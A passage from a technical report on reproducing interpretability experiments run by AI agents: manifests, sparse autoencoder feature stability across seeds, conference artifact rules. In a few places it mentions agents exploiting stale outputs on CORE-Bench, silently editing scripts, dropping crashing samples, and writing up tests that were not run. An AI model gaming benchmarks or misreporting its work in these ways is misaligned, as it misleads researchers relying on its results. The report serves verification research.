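The effect also depends on the model. TransformerLens skips the centring step for Gemma 2 because that model's normalisation rescales activations without subtracting the mean. TransformerLens also has a loading function that leaves the weights unchanged, and NNsight uses the original weights. The manifest has to record the loading function and its options.

Precision and hardware matter most for features near their firing threshold. Many dictionaries set a feature's strength to zero below a threshold, so a small rounding difference can switch a borderline feature on or off. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common for large models, has no values between 20 and 20.125. Changing the graphics card or batch size can also change the order in which numbers are added, which changes the rounding.

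### Dictionary, text, intervention and outputs

A feature number identifies a feature only within a particular dictionary. SAELens, the usual library for training and loading sparse autoencoders, finds a public dictionary by a release name and an identifier within that release. The settings stored with the dictionary normally include the subject model, the point in the network where the dictionary reads activations, and whether the training text included a beginning-of-sequence token. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, gives each feature an address containing the model, the dictionary and the feature number, and shows texts on which the feature fires strongly. The SAELens name and the Neuronpedia address are both good ways to point to a feature, but neither contains a hash of the dictionary's weights, so the manifest has to add one, along with the commit hash of the repository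 that holds the weights.

The manifest needs the text dataset's revision and the numbers of the rows used. Dataset owners correct, remove and reorder rows, so "the first 200 examples" can change from one month to the next. A checker also needs to know how the agent chose the rows and how many it discarded. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, a paper on checking machine learning results, report seeing researchers leave difficult samples out of their tests. An agent can do this unintentionally, for example by dropping every prompt on which its code crashed.

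A seed repeats a random draw only if the library, the order of the data and the order of the random calls stay the same. The manifest should therefore include the drawn rows or control features as well as the seed. Some sources of randomness, such as a language model behind a company's interface, have no seed that a user can set. For these, *Position* (Mo, 2026), a paper on science done with AI agents, recommends doing several runs and reporting how much they vary.

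A finding such as "removing the feature lowers the output" needs definitions of both "removing" and "output". Removing a feature can mean subtracting its contribution from the activation, setting it to its average strength, or replacing the whole activation with the dictionary's reconstruction minus that feature. The experimenter can do any of these at one token or at every token. The output can be a probability, its logarithm, or the difference between two answers' scores. A fall in probability from 0.62 to 0.42 can be reported as a drop of 0.20, a relative drop of 32%, or a drop of 0.39 in the natural logarithm. If a report gives only one of these numbers without its unit, a rerun that reproduces the result can appear not to match.

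Raw outputs are the results for each example before averaging. Without them, a checker who gets a different average can't tell whether every example changed a little or a few changed a lot. A few large changes usually point to a bug or a bad row of data, while small changes everywhere suggest rounding or a different model version.

Finally, one command should regenerate every number in the report. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) describes how numbers go out of date without such a command. A script in step 2 writes a data file that step 8 uses. An agent later edits the script without telling the researcher, and the step 8 result no longer matches the code. Running everything from the beginning exposes the problem. The command also has to ignore or delete old outputs, because they gave some agents a shortcut on CORE-Bench.

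A command may run without error and still not support the claim that comes with it. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, describe a case from The AI Scientist, a system that automates whole research papers. The plan called for testing several values of a setting k. Later code edits reduced this to one value, but the write-up still described the broader test. They argue that a log of what ran is not enough, because it does not link each claim to its evidence. A manifest can provide that link by listing, for each number in the report, the output file and the part of the code that produced it.

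### An invented manifest, with three entries removed

The finding, model, dictionary and numbers in this example are invented. An agent studies how a language model handles citations of United States Supreme Court cases, such as "Brown v. Board of Education, 347 U.S. 483", where 347 is the volume and 483 the page. It reports that feature 7203 of a public dictionary fires on these citations, and that removing the feature lowers the probability of " U" as the token after the volume number from 0.62 to 0.42. The manifest shows only the first few characters of each hash.

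| Entry | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Subject model | example-org/open-2b, commit 9b1e…; weights file hash 4c07… |
| Tokenizer | Same commit; file hash a1d2…; beginning marker added; token numbers of every passage in tokens.csv |
| Software | Lock file with the exact version of all 61 packages, hash 77fe… |
| Loading | Loaded without rewriting the weights |
| Dictionary | example-org/open-2b-dictionaries, commit e350…, file layer_12/width_16k/l0_80, hash 08bb…; reads the running total after layer 12; feature 7203 |
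| Text | example-org/court-opinions, commit 51fa…; row numbers and the position of each volume number in rows.csv, with the marker as position 0 |
| Selection | 1,000 passages drawn at random from all that contain a Supreme Court citation; kept the 400 where feature 7203 has a strength above zero at the volume number |
| Seeds | 17, for the draw of 1,000 passages; no other random step |
| Precision and hardware | Model in bfloat16, dictionary in 32-bit; one Nvidia H100; 16 passages at a time |
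| Intervention | At the volume number only, replace the activation h with h − z·d, where z is the feature's strength and d its direction |
| Metric | Probability of " U" as the next token, averaged over the 400 passages, with and without the intervention |
| Raw outputs | For each passage: z, both probabilities, and the layer-12 activation at the volume number; one hash per passage |
| Command | run_all.sh, which deletes old results, repeats every step and writes the numbers for the report |

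**Without the tokenizer entry**, a checker has the text but doesn't know the token numbers or that the agent added a marker. Suppose the checker's tokenizer doesn't add one. If every word and punctuation mark in "Brown v. Board of Education, 347" is one token, the volume number is at position 8 with the marker and at position 7 without it. The script reads position 8, which is now " U". The next token is a full stop, so the probability of another " U" is close to zero. The checker gets a starting probability of about 0.00 instead of 0.62, and the feature doesn't fire in most passages. A careful checker would recognize this as a fault in the setup and look for the cause.

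If the selection entry is missing and the row list contains only the original draw, a checker will run the experiment on all 1,000 passages. The feature has zero strength at the volume number in 600 of them, so subtracting z·d changes nothing there. The average drop is then 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.08, well below the reported 0.20. Both numbers are correct for their own passages, but the checker would probably conclude that the agent exaggerated. The selection entry matters for the other half of the finding too. A report that the feature "fired on all 400 test passages" would be true by construction, because the agent kept only passages where it fired. The relevant figure is 40%, the share of the original 1,000 passages where the feature fired.

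Without the intervention entry, a checker has to guess what "removing" feature 7203 means. One common method replaces the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, leaving out feature 7203, but this also removes whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Suppose the activation is (4, 3), where feature 7203 contributes (3.5, 0), the other features contribute (0, 2), and the dictionary misses (0.5, 1). If the rest of the model adds the activation's two numbers, the output is 7 before the removal.

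- The agent subtracts the feature's contribution and gets (0.5, 3), for an output of 3.5 and a drop of 3.5.
- The checker uses the reconstruction without the feature and gets (0, 2), for an output of 2 and a drop of 5.

The part the dictionary missed, which has nothing to do with feature 7203, accounts for 1.5 of the checker's drop. In the invented experiment, the checker might see the probability fall from 0.62 to 0.31 and report that the finding held up with an even larger effect. The error would go unnoticed, and the supposed confirmation would rest partly on a different experiment. The checker could avoid this by using the full reconstruction, with feature 7203 included, as the baseline. In the worked case, the full reconstruction gives an output of 5.5, so the drop is again 3.5. In a real network, which isn't linear, the two drops would be close at best.

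### What stored activations can and cannot show

The manifest above includes an activation for each passage. With those activations and the dictionary, a checker can recompute the strength of feature 7203 in all 1,000 passages and confirm that it fires in 400, if the agent also stored the 600 rejected passages. This takes seconds on a laptop and does not require the subject model. The checker can also use the same data to test, for example, whether another feature fires on more of the citations or whether a different threshold changes the count.

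Hicsonmez and colleagues propose something similar for machine learning papers in general. Authors would submit the files of model outputs behind each main result, plus a notebook that computes the reported score from them, and a reviewer would run the notebook. Five experienced reviewers tried two examples. A short script took about five minutes on average, and a longer one with a custom metric took between 45 minutes and an hour. The procedure catches mistakes in calculating and copying numbers, but Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors could forge the files.

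Stored activations have the same weakness, because nothing in them identifies the model that computed them. They could come from another revision of the model, a fine-tuned copy, or a program that generated synthetic data, as happened at Goodfire. Recomputing the count of 400 therefore confirms only the arithmetic.

A checker also can't work out the effect of an intervention from stored activations. In the example, the altered activation passes through every layer after layer 12 before the model produces a probability, and the stored files don't record how those layers respond to the change. If the probabilities from the patched runs are stored too, the checker can recompute the average of 0.42 but has to trust that the runs took place. Checking an intervention is easier only at the last layer, where the final normalisation and output matrix, a small part of the weights, are enough to turn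 an altered activation into a probability.

If the agent publishes a hash of its activation file, anyone who later downloads the file can confirm that it hasn't changed since the hash was published. The hash doesn't show where the numbers came from, because a file of made-up numbers can be hashed too.

A checker can establish where stored activations came from by recomputing a sample of them. After the agent publishes its hashes, the checker picks passages at random, runs the stated model on them and compares the results with the stored activations, allowing a tolerance because hardware affects rounding. If a fraction f of the stored rows are wrong, the chance that k random picks all miss them is (1 − f)ᵏ. For f = 5% and k = 60, that is about 4.6%, so 60 passages would expose the problem about 95% of the time. Catching errors in only 1% of rows with similar confidence takes about 300 passages.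 If the agent used the wrong model revision throughout, one passage is usually enough to reveal it.

The order of events matters because an agent that knew in advance which passages the checker would pick could compute those correctly and invent the rest. A separate hash for each passage also lets the checker test a few rows without downloading the whole file. To recompute layer-12 activations, the checker only needs to run the model up to that layer. Checking the intervention requires full runs, with and without the patch, but again only for the sampled passages. This method can't detect passages the agent left out of the files, which is another reason to store the rejected ones. It also requires access to the weights, so for a closed model someone inside the company would have to run the check.

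### What conferences ask for

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose code and data pass some form of check. Sysartifacts' *Badges*, a set of guidelines for systems conferences, gives the current wording of three. "Artifacts Available" requires the authors to place their materials in a public archive with a unique identifier. "Functional" requires reviewers to find the materials documented, consistent, complete and usable. "Results Reproduced" requires someone other than the authors to obtain the main results, partly with the authors' materials. In ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, "reproducibility" means that an independent group gets the same result with the authors' materials, and "replicability" means that it gets the same result with materials developed independently. Older ACM rules gave the two words the opposite meanings, so a reader has to check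 a badge's date to know what the reviewers did.

ETAPS, a group of European software conferences that follows ACM's rules, defines an artifact as a digital object that authors either create for a study or generate by conducting it. This definition is broad enough for interpretability because it includes stored activations, which are generated by running the experiment. Some conferences have stricter requirements. According to secartifacts, a site for artifact evaluation at security conferences, authors who use a repository that can change must give a stable reference to the evaluated version, such as a commit hash or tag.

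Machine learning conferences require more paperwork but do less inspection. NeurIPS, one of the largest, rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist. One question on it covers whether authors provide the code, data and instructions for their main results, including the exact command and environment. Others cover the version of any existing asset, the type of hardware, the memory and running time, and whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example on failed attempts. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, such as the code being proprietary. Under the guidelines, a paper can't be rejected just for missing code unless the code is central to its contribution.

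For the main track, NeurIPS (2026) also allows authors to submit a ZIP file of code and data of up to 100 MB. That is enough for one layer of GPT-2 small's activations on about 32,000 tokens at full precision. The code should ideally run on its own, and authors have to explain if it doesn't. They must describe any use of agents that is an important, original or non-standard part of the method, but not "basic code assistance". An agent that designed and ran the experiments would seem to count as important, but the authors make that judgement, and the rule doesn't require them to share the agent's prompts or logs. Even in its track for reproducibility studies, NeurIPS only strongly recommends that authors share their code. ICML encourages authors to submit code and considers whether it is available when deciding on papers.

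Venues for AI-written work focus on what the AI did. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that required an AI system as first author, had authors rate the AI's share of the work at each stage, from hypothesis to writing, and fill in a checklist modelled on the one from NeurIPS. In *Reproducing ICML 2026* (ICML 2026 Agent Repro, 2026), a public event from July 15 to August 2, people directed coding agents to rerun papers from the conference and published a logbook for each attempt. The organisers asked for logbooks to include the experiments, results, failures and simplifications. Asking for simplifications is unusual, and it is useful because an unreported simplification, the 20-example limit, caused the mismatch in the acronym project.

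Proposals for agent-run research go further than any of these rules. Mo wants papers to list each agent's model version, access date, system prompt and sampling settings, and to archive the full interaction logs alongside the seeds, library versions and hardware. Barnes suggests a six-level scale for AI-assisted analyses, from results that are under version control and verified by a person to a public archive that independent researchers have regenerated and cryptographically signed.

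### How much researchers share

Checklists have had little measurable effect on what authors provide. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to read 56,800 papers published from 2014 to 2024 at five leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML. For the 52,328 papers with experiments, the models recorded whether each documented its code, datasets, data splits, pseudocode, hardware, software versions and experimental setup.

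The share of papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, and the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. The share with all seven items rose only from 0.1% to 1.7%. Coakley and colleagues compared trends before and after each conference introduced its checklist or, for ICLR, an optional statement. Documentation improved faster afterwards in 15 of 35 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Hardware was the exception, as authors began to report it much more often, particularly at NeurIPS.

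These figures describe only what appears in a paper's text. A paper counts as having open code if it contains a link to code, even if the link is broken or the code is incomplete. The models were not given supplementary files, where authors often put such details, so the 1.7% may be too low.

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They multiplied success rates from an earlier study, 86% for papers with code and data and 33% for papers with data only, by the share of papers in each group, and did not rerun anything themselves. For 2024, 64% × 0.86 + 27% × 0.33 gives about 64%. The 86% comes from six successes in seven attempts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 97%. The estimate therefore mostly reflects how many papers link to code.

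The share of papers with public code may also have stopped rising. Hicsonmez and colleagues looked at papers accepted from 2021 to 2025 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two computer vision conferences. The share fell markedly at all five in 2025, and at ICLR it began falling in 2023. Coakley and colleagues found that the share at ICLR was flat from 2022 to 2024, which is roughly consistent given the different methods.

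Developers of research agents often release code without the seeds or execution traces a checker needs to repeat a run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research, most built on language models. Developers released code for 83% of the systems, but seeds or execution traces for only 38%.

### What nobody asks for

The table sets the entries of the manifest against the closest request in these rules and proposals.

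| Entry | Closest existing request |
|---|---|
| Model revision | NeurIPS asks for the version of existing assets |
| Hash of the weights file | None |
| Tokenizer settings or token numbers | None |
| Library versions | NeurIPS asks for the environment; Mo for the versions |
| Rewriting of weights on loading | None |
| Dictionary file and the point where it reads | NeurIPS asks for the version of existing assets, but not the point in the network |
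| Dataset revision and row numbers | NeurIPS asks for versions and data splits, but not rows |
| Selection rule and number of discarded examples | None |
| Seeds | Mo asks for them |
| Precision and hardware | NeurIPS asks for hardware, but not precision |
| Intervention and metric | General requests for experimental detail |
| Results for each example | Hicsonmez and colleagues propose them |
| One command | NeurIPS asks for the exact command |

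ACM requires artifacts to be "complete", so a strict reviewer could demand all of these, but only a reviewer who already knew that a loading function can change a model's weights would think to ask about the loading options. Some of the missing entries are easy to supply, because a script can automatically record the file hash, the token numbers and the loading options when it runs. The selection rule is harder to record, because an agent may try several sets of prompts before settling on one, and the final script contains only the set it kept.

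## Why must the exact feature dictionary be supplied?

The manifest in the last section identifies the dictionary by a commit and a hash of its file. An agent that trained its own dictionary might instead supply the training code, text and settings. A checker who trains a dictionary from these will get one that reconstructs the model's activations about equally well, but many of its features will be different.

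### What training leaves open

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths z, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation ĥ of the activation:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of trained weights, b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The function σ sets most strengths to zero. In a TopK autoencoder it keeps only the k largest strengths for each token, and in the older ReLU type it removes the negative ones. Training looks for weights that make the loss small:

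L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α·R(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many features at once. In a ReLU autoencoder, R(z) is usually the sum of the feature strengths (an L1 penalty). A TopK autoencoder can omit this penalty because σ already limits the number of active features.

The order of the features doesn't affect this loss. Shuffling the rows of W_enc and b_enc and the columns of W_dec in the same way leaves ĥ unchanged but renumbers the features.

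The feature directions can also differ between dictionaries. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the autoencoder may use two features per token. Dictionary A has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and dictionary B has (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). For the activation (3, 4), A gives strengths of 3 and 4. B gives 4.8 and 1.4, since 4.8 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1.4 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both reconstruct the activation exactly, so a TopK loss doesn't favor either one. But removing A's first feature leaves (0, 4), and removing B's first feature leaves (−0.84, 1.12), so the same experiment on "feature 1" changes the model differently depending on the dictionary.

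An L1 penalty can break such a tie. For (3, 4) the strengths add up to 7 in A and 6.2 in B, which favours B. For (0, 5) they add up to 5 in A and 7 in B, which favours A. Over all the training text, one dictionary will usually have the lower total. This may partly explain why dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty vary less between seeds than TopK dictionaries do.

Real activations consist of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a dictionary has thousands of directions, so there are far more ways to reach a similar loss. Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the loss function has many local optima. The random starting weights determine which one training reaches.

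### How many features return with another seed

Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed for the starting weights. To compare two dictionaries, they used the Hungarian algorithm to pair features one to one so that the total cosine similarity was as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They paired the features once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

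Only 30% of features were shared between dictionaries trained with different seeds on one feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, where each dictionary had 131,000 features. For Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features, 42% were shared. Training more dictionaries slowly increased the number of features with a match, but with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no match in any of the other eight.

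Some of the unmatched features have clear meanings. Feature 12314 in one Pythia dictionary responds to abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, much like the invented feature 7203 in the last section. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 when a language model used it to predict where the feature fires. The closest partner the algorithm found in the other dictionary was feature 6024, which responds to short strings of characters inside longer words, and the average cosine between the two was 0.10. By contrast, feature 1817 in one dictionary and feature 66 in the other both respond to adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes" and have an average cosine of 0.97, although their numbers are unrelated.

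Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual feature returns. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. They took one dictionary as the reference and searched the other N = 95 for each of its features:

p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N, where Xᵢ = Σₖ 1[ maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7 ]

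Here eᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i in the reference dictionary, and eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the direction of feature j in dictionary k. The bracket is 1 if dictionary k has at least one feature close enough to feature i, and 0 otherwise. Xᵢ is the number of dictionaries in which feature i reappears, and p̂ᵢ estimates the probability that it will reappear in a newly trained dictionary.

The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, about 10% reappeared in at most 5%, and relatively few fell in between. More training did not remove the unstable group, which still made up about 8% of features after 10 billion tokens.

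### Why one study found 30% and the other 75%

The two headline figures measure the same kind of quantity, because the mean of p̂ is also the average share of the reference dictionary's features that have a match in another dictionary. The experiments differ in nearly every other way.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Feedforward network | Running total after layer 7 |
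| Features per dictionary | 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Rule for a match | Same one-to-one partner for encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | Any feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 |
| Average share with a match | 30% | About 75% |

One-to-one pairing makes little difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to it, they got nearly the same set of matches, and Paulo and Belrose also found little difference when they tried nearest neighbours. Requiring the encoder weights to match as well can matter a great deal. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied rules with and without this requirement to the same small dictionaries, trained on images of handwritten digits. In one set-up, 48% of features had a close decoder match, but only 1.7% passed the stricter test.

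The share of features that match across seeds also varies with dictionary size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8% of features in dictionaries of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, although the largest dictionaries also allowed twice as many features to fire at once. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a match rate of 93.3% across five seeds for a dictionary of only 15 features.

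The share of unstable features also depends on the subject model and the type of autoencoder. With 65,536 features at layer 7, Gerasimov and colleagues classed 47% of features as unstable for Pythia-160M and 5% for GPT-2. On GPT-2 at 16,384 features, only 0.3% of features were unstable in ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, but these autoencoders explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the main TopK version.

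This helps explain why early work was more optimistic. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 small and found that different seeds gave similar features. When they used a loss that rewarded only matching the model's final predictions, the dictionaries differed a lot between seeds. Evidently, many sets of features lead to the same predictions, and requiring the autoencoder to reconstruct the activations rules most of them out.

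No single percentage describes how reproducible features are in general, so a report that gives one needs to include the model, dictionary size, type of autoencoder and matching rule used to measure it.

### What a claim about "feature 4,217" refers to

Suppose an agent reports that feature 4,217 of a GPT-2 dictionary detects legal citations, and a checker finds a match for it in 38 of 95 retrained dictionaries. The feature's reappearance rate is 38/95 = 0.4, with a 95% interval of about 0.30 to 0.50 if the training seeds are independent.

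Even if everything the agent measured was correct, a checker who trains one new dictionary has a 60% chance of finding no match. With three new dictionaries, the chance of finding no match is 0.6³, or about 22%, and it takes six to bring it below 5%. One failed search is therefore weak evidence against the agent. Finding a match in one new dictionary is also weak evidence that the model has one fixed direction for legal citations, because it would happen 40% of the time with a feature that most training runs don't find.

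The number 4,217 doesn't help in this search because it belongs to only one dictionary. Even when two paired features share a number, they may respond to different things. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) paired the features of a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens with those of one trained on 500 million. Their algorithm paired feature 2782 in the small-data dictionary with feature 2782 in the other. The small-data feature responds to the word "average" and nearby mathematical expressions, while the other responds to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. Their average cosine was below 0.2. Feature 1507 also kept its number, but both versions respond to comparative adjectives and adverbs. Features can keep their numbers if two training runs start from the same weights, so a checker who looked up features by number would sometimes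 be right by accident.

The 0.7 threshold is also looser than it sounds. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, and since 0.7² is 0.49, about half of the squared length of a barely matching direction is orthogonal to the original. Subtracting the matched feature from an activation may therefore have a noticeably different effect from subtracting the original, even though 0.7 is far above the average absolute cosine of about 0.035 between random directions in 512 dimensions. A report on a retrained dictionary should give the cosine as well as the verdict "matched".

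### Cheaper dictionaries and steadier ones

A checker who retrains the dictionary may want to save money by using less data. Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They kept the number of training steps the same and did not vary the seed.

Early in training, the autoencoders reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but most of their features didn't match. For BatchTopK autoencoders (which limit active features per batch of tokens instead of per token) on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict test rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. For ReLU autoencoders, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. A checker's dictionary could therefore score well on the usual quality measures and contain almost none of the features in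 the original finding. Since the study compared everything with a single reference, it doesn't show how close to 100% a checker could get. Two dictionaries trained from different seeds on 500 million tokens each might not share much more than 28.9% of their features.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two such dictionaries should converge on the same features as the data grows, provided four conditions hold. Both runs must have the same training objective, the data samples must represent the same distribution, training must get close to the best possible loss, and all the best solutions must share one set of features, apart from their order. More data can help with the sampling and the optimisation, but if several dictionaries are equally good, as in the example with A and B, no amount of data will ensure that both runs find the same one. The study recommends explicitly checking reproducibility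 whenever a finding treats individual features as scientific objects.

Jedryszek and Crook instead changed the training, adding a penalty on the size of the weights, λ(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²), to the loss of TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M. Across three seeds, the share of live features that were strictly shared rose from under 2% to about 35%. (They call a feature live if its encoder and decoder weights still point in roughly similar directions after training.) Among features for which a language model could write a valid explanation, the rate at which steering changed Pythia's text in the expected way rose from 6.3% to 13.0%.

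The penalty raises the share of features that return from 2% to 35%, partly by killing about 90% of all features. In the setting used for the steering tests, 16,384 features were live without the penalty and 1,699 with it. The number that return therefore rises only from about 330 to about 600, while the number that don't return falls from over 16,000 to about 1,100. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from arriving at a suitable dictionary size, but they did not compare their result with an ordinary dictionary of 1,700 features. They also tested only one small language model.

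Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features of many dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and trained the result briefly. This dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features, but building it requires several complete training runs. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports more stable features from a modified training method on Gemma 2 2B, and argues that an earlier technique, archetypal autoencoders, appeared stable because its runs shared the same starting weights. Similarly, a checker who retrains from the agent's own starting weights may find that the features agree without testing whether they depend on those weights.

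### Re-execution with the file, replication without it

Rerunning an experiment requires the identical dictionary file, because the reported numbers were computed with one particular set of weights. Retraining from the same seed and code may not reproduce those weights, since rounding differences between hardware and library versions can build up over millions of training steps. Publishing only the direction that the finding concerns is not enough either. In a ReLU autoencoder, a checker can compute a feature's strength from that feature's encoder weights, but in a TopK autoencoder the feature fires only if it is among the k strongest, which depends on all the other features.

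The dictionary file is usually small enough to share. A dictionary of 16,384 features for GPT-2's 768-number activations has about 25 million weights, or about 100 MB at 32-bit precision. That is about the NeurIPS limit for supplementary files, so a public repository is a better place for it. Training a new dictionary takes far more compute than downloading an existing one.

Replication with a retrained dictionary is a stronger test because it checks whether the feature depends on the particular training run. Before looking at the results, the checker should fix a rule for deciding which new feature, if any, corresponds to the old one. Otherwise the checker can easily search through thousands of features until one gives the desired effect.

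Matching by direction means finding the new feature with the highest cosine similarity to the original, as the studies above did. It needs only the two dictionary files, but it can pair features that behave differently, as the loose threshold shows. Matching by effect means removing a feature from each dictionary in turn and comparing how the model's output changes on the same passages. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) makes this comparison across autoencoders trained separately with different seeds. Matching by effect is closer to what most findings are about, but it requires the subject model, and two unrelated features can have similar effects. For the legal-citation feature, a checker could use direction to pick a candidate and then test whether it fires on the same passages and lowers the same probability.

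If no single feature corresponds to the original, a group of features might. In the earlier example, dictionary B has no feature equal to A's (1, 0), but a combination of its two directions produces it: 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1, 0). The autoencoder could not use this combination, since strengths can't be negative. But B's two features span the same plane as A's, so removing both features leaves (0, 0) in either dictionary. A finding about the pair would therefore replicate, even though a finding about either feature alone would not.

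### When does the instability matter?

Many researchers treat seed dependence as a serious problem for claims about single features. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across seeds, with rare and context-specific ones varying most, and recommends reporting stability alongside reconstruction loss. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that consistency should be a priority for the field and is achievable, citing a score of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders with suitable design choices. This score is the average similarity between paired features, not the share of features that reappeared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

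Gerasimov and colleagues offer the best evidence that the instability is often harmless. They switched off stable and unstable features and measured how much worse the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions became. They switched off four times as many unstable features, because these fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%), but this still did much less damage than switching off the stable ones. Many unstable features respond to spelling, such as words containing a certain string of letters, while stable ones more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles.

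The unstable features also behave more regularly as a group than individually. The main directions they span in one dictionary account for the unstable features of another almost as well as for those of the first. In an artificial dataset with known true features, 20 of the 100 features lay in a single plane. Training kept finding the plane, but each of the 20 features returned in only about a quarter of the retrained dictionaries. The researchers caution that this does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. The unstable features in GPT-2 also occupy a large region. By the researchers' measure, its effective dimension is about 60% of the full 768, so saying that something lies "in the unstable subspace" narrows down its location only a little.

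*PhysSAE* (2026) reports a similar split for neural networks trained on physics equations. Retraining the autoencoders with different seeds gave quite different dictionary features, while the paper's measure of where causal effects are concentrated stayed stable when the physics networks were retrained. The two results aren't directly comparable because they come from retraining different models.

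Whether seed dependence undermines a finding depends on the type of claim. "Subtracting this direction lowers the probability of the next word" is about a fixed list of numbers and a fixed model, so it remains true even if no other dictionary contains that direction. A reappearance rate of 0.4 is a real weakness for the claim "The model has a feature for legal citations", which implies that the model itself represents them as a unit. Claims about a group of features, or the space they span, fall in between and need their own test across seeds.

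The evidence that unstable features matter little comes from averages over ordinary text. A feature that fires on one token in a million hardly affects such an average, even if it matters greatly on the few texts where it fires. Safety researchers may care most about features like this, such as one that responds to a rare trigger phrase, so the averages are less reassuring for safety work than for the study of grammar.

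Negative findings depend the most on which dictionary was used. If an agent searches one dictionary and reports that the model has no feature for some concept, rerunning the search on that dictionary will give the same result. But a feature with a reappearance rate of 0.4 is missing from 60% of dictionaries, and the agent may have searched one of those.

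## How close must a second run come to the first?

A checker can't tell much from a difference between two runs without knowing what changed. Training a new dictionary may lose half of the original features, while repeating a patch with the original file may change the result only in the fourth decimal place. Four things can change between runs. Roughly from largest effect to smallest, they are the method's settings, the examples, the random seed, and the numerical details of hardware, batching and precision. This order is a rule of thumb, since no single study measures all four on one experiment, and it can fail when an experiment trains something or has the subject model write text.

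### Measuring the overlap between two circuits

Most of the evidence on settings and examples comes from studies of circuits, which compare two circuits by their edges (the connections between components). The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no common edge. If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 15, they have 25 distinct edges between them, so the index is 15/25 = 0.6, even though each circuit shares 75% of its edges with the other. To score above 0.8, two 20-edge circuits must share at least 18 edges.

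The index also drops when circuits differ in size. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 20-edge one scores 0.5, although the two don't contradict each other. A report should therefore give the sizes and the number of shared edges along with the index.

### Method settings

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, ICML 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate, much as a poll estimates what voters think. A circuit-finding program first scores every edge on every prompt. Computing the exact score by activation patching takes two runs of the model for each edge on each prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so a single prompt takes about 65,000 runs.

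Most researchers use an approximation instead. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an activation between the clean and counterfactual prompts by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to small changes in that activation. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. The program then combines the scores from all prompts, keeps the edges with the largest scores and discards any that aren't on a path from input to output. An agent has to choose a setting at each step and may not report it.

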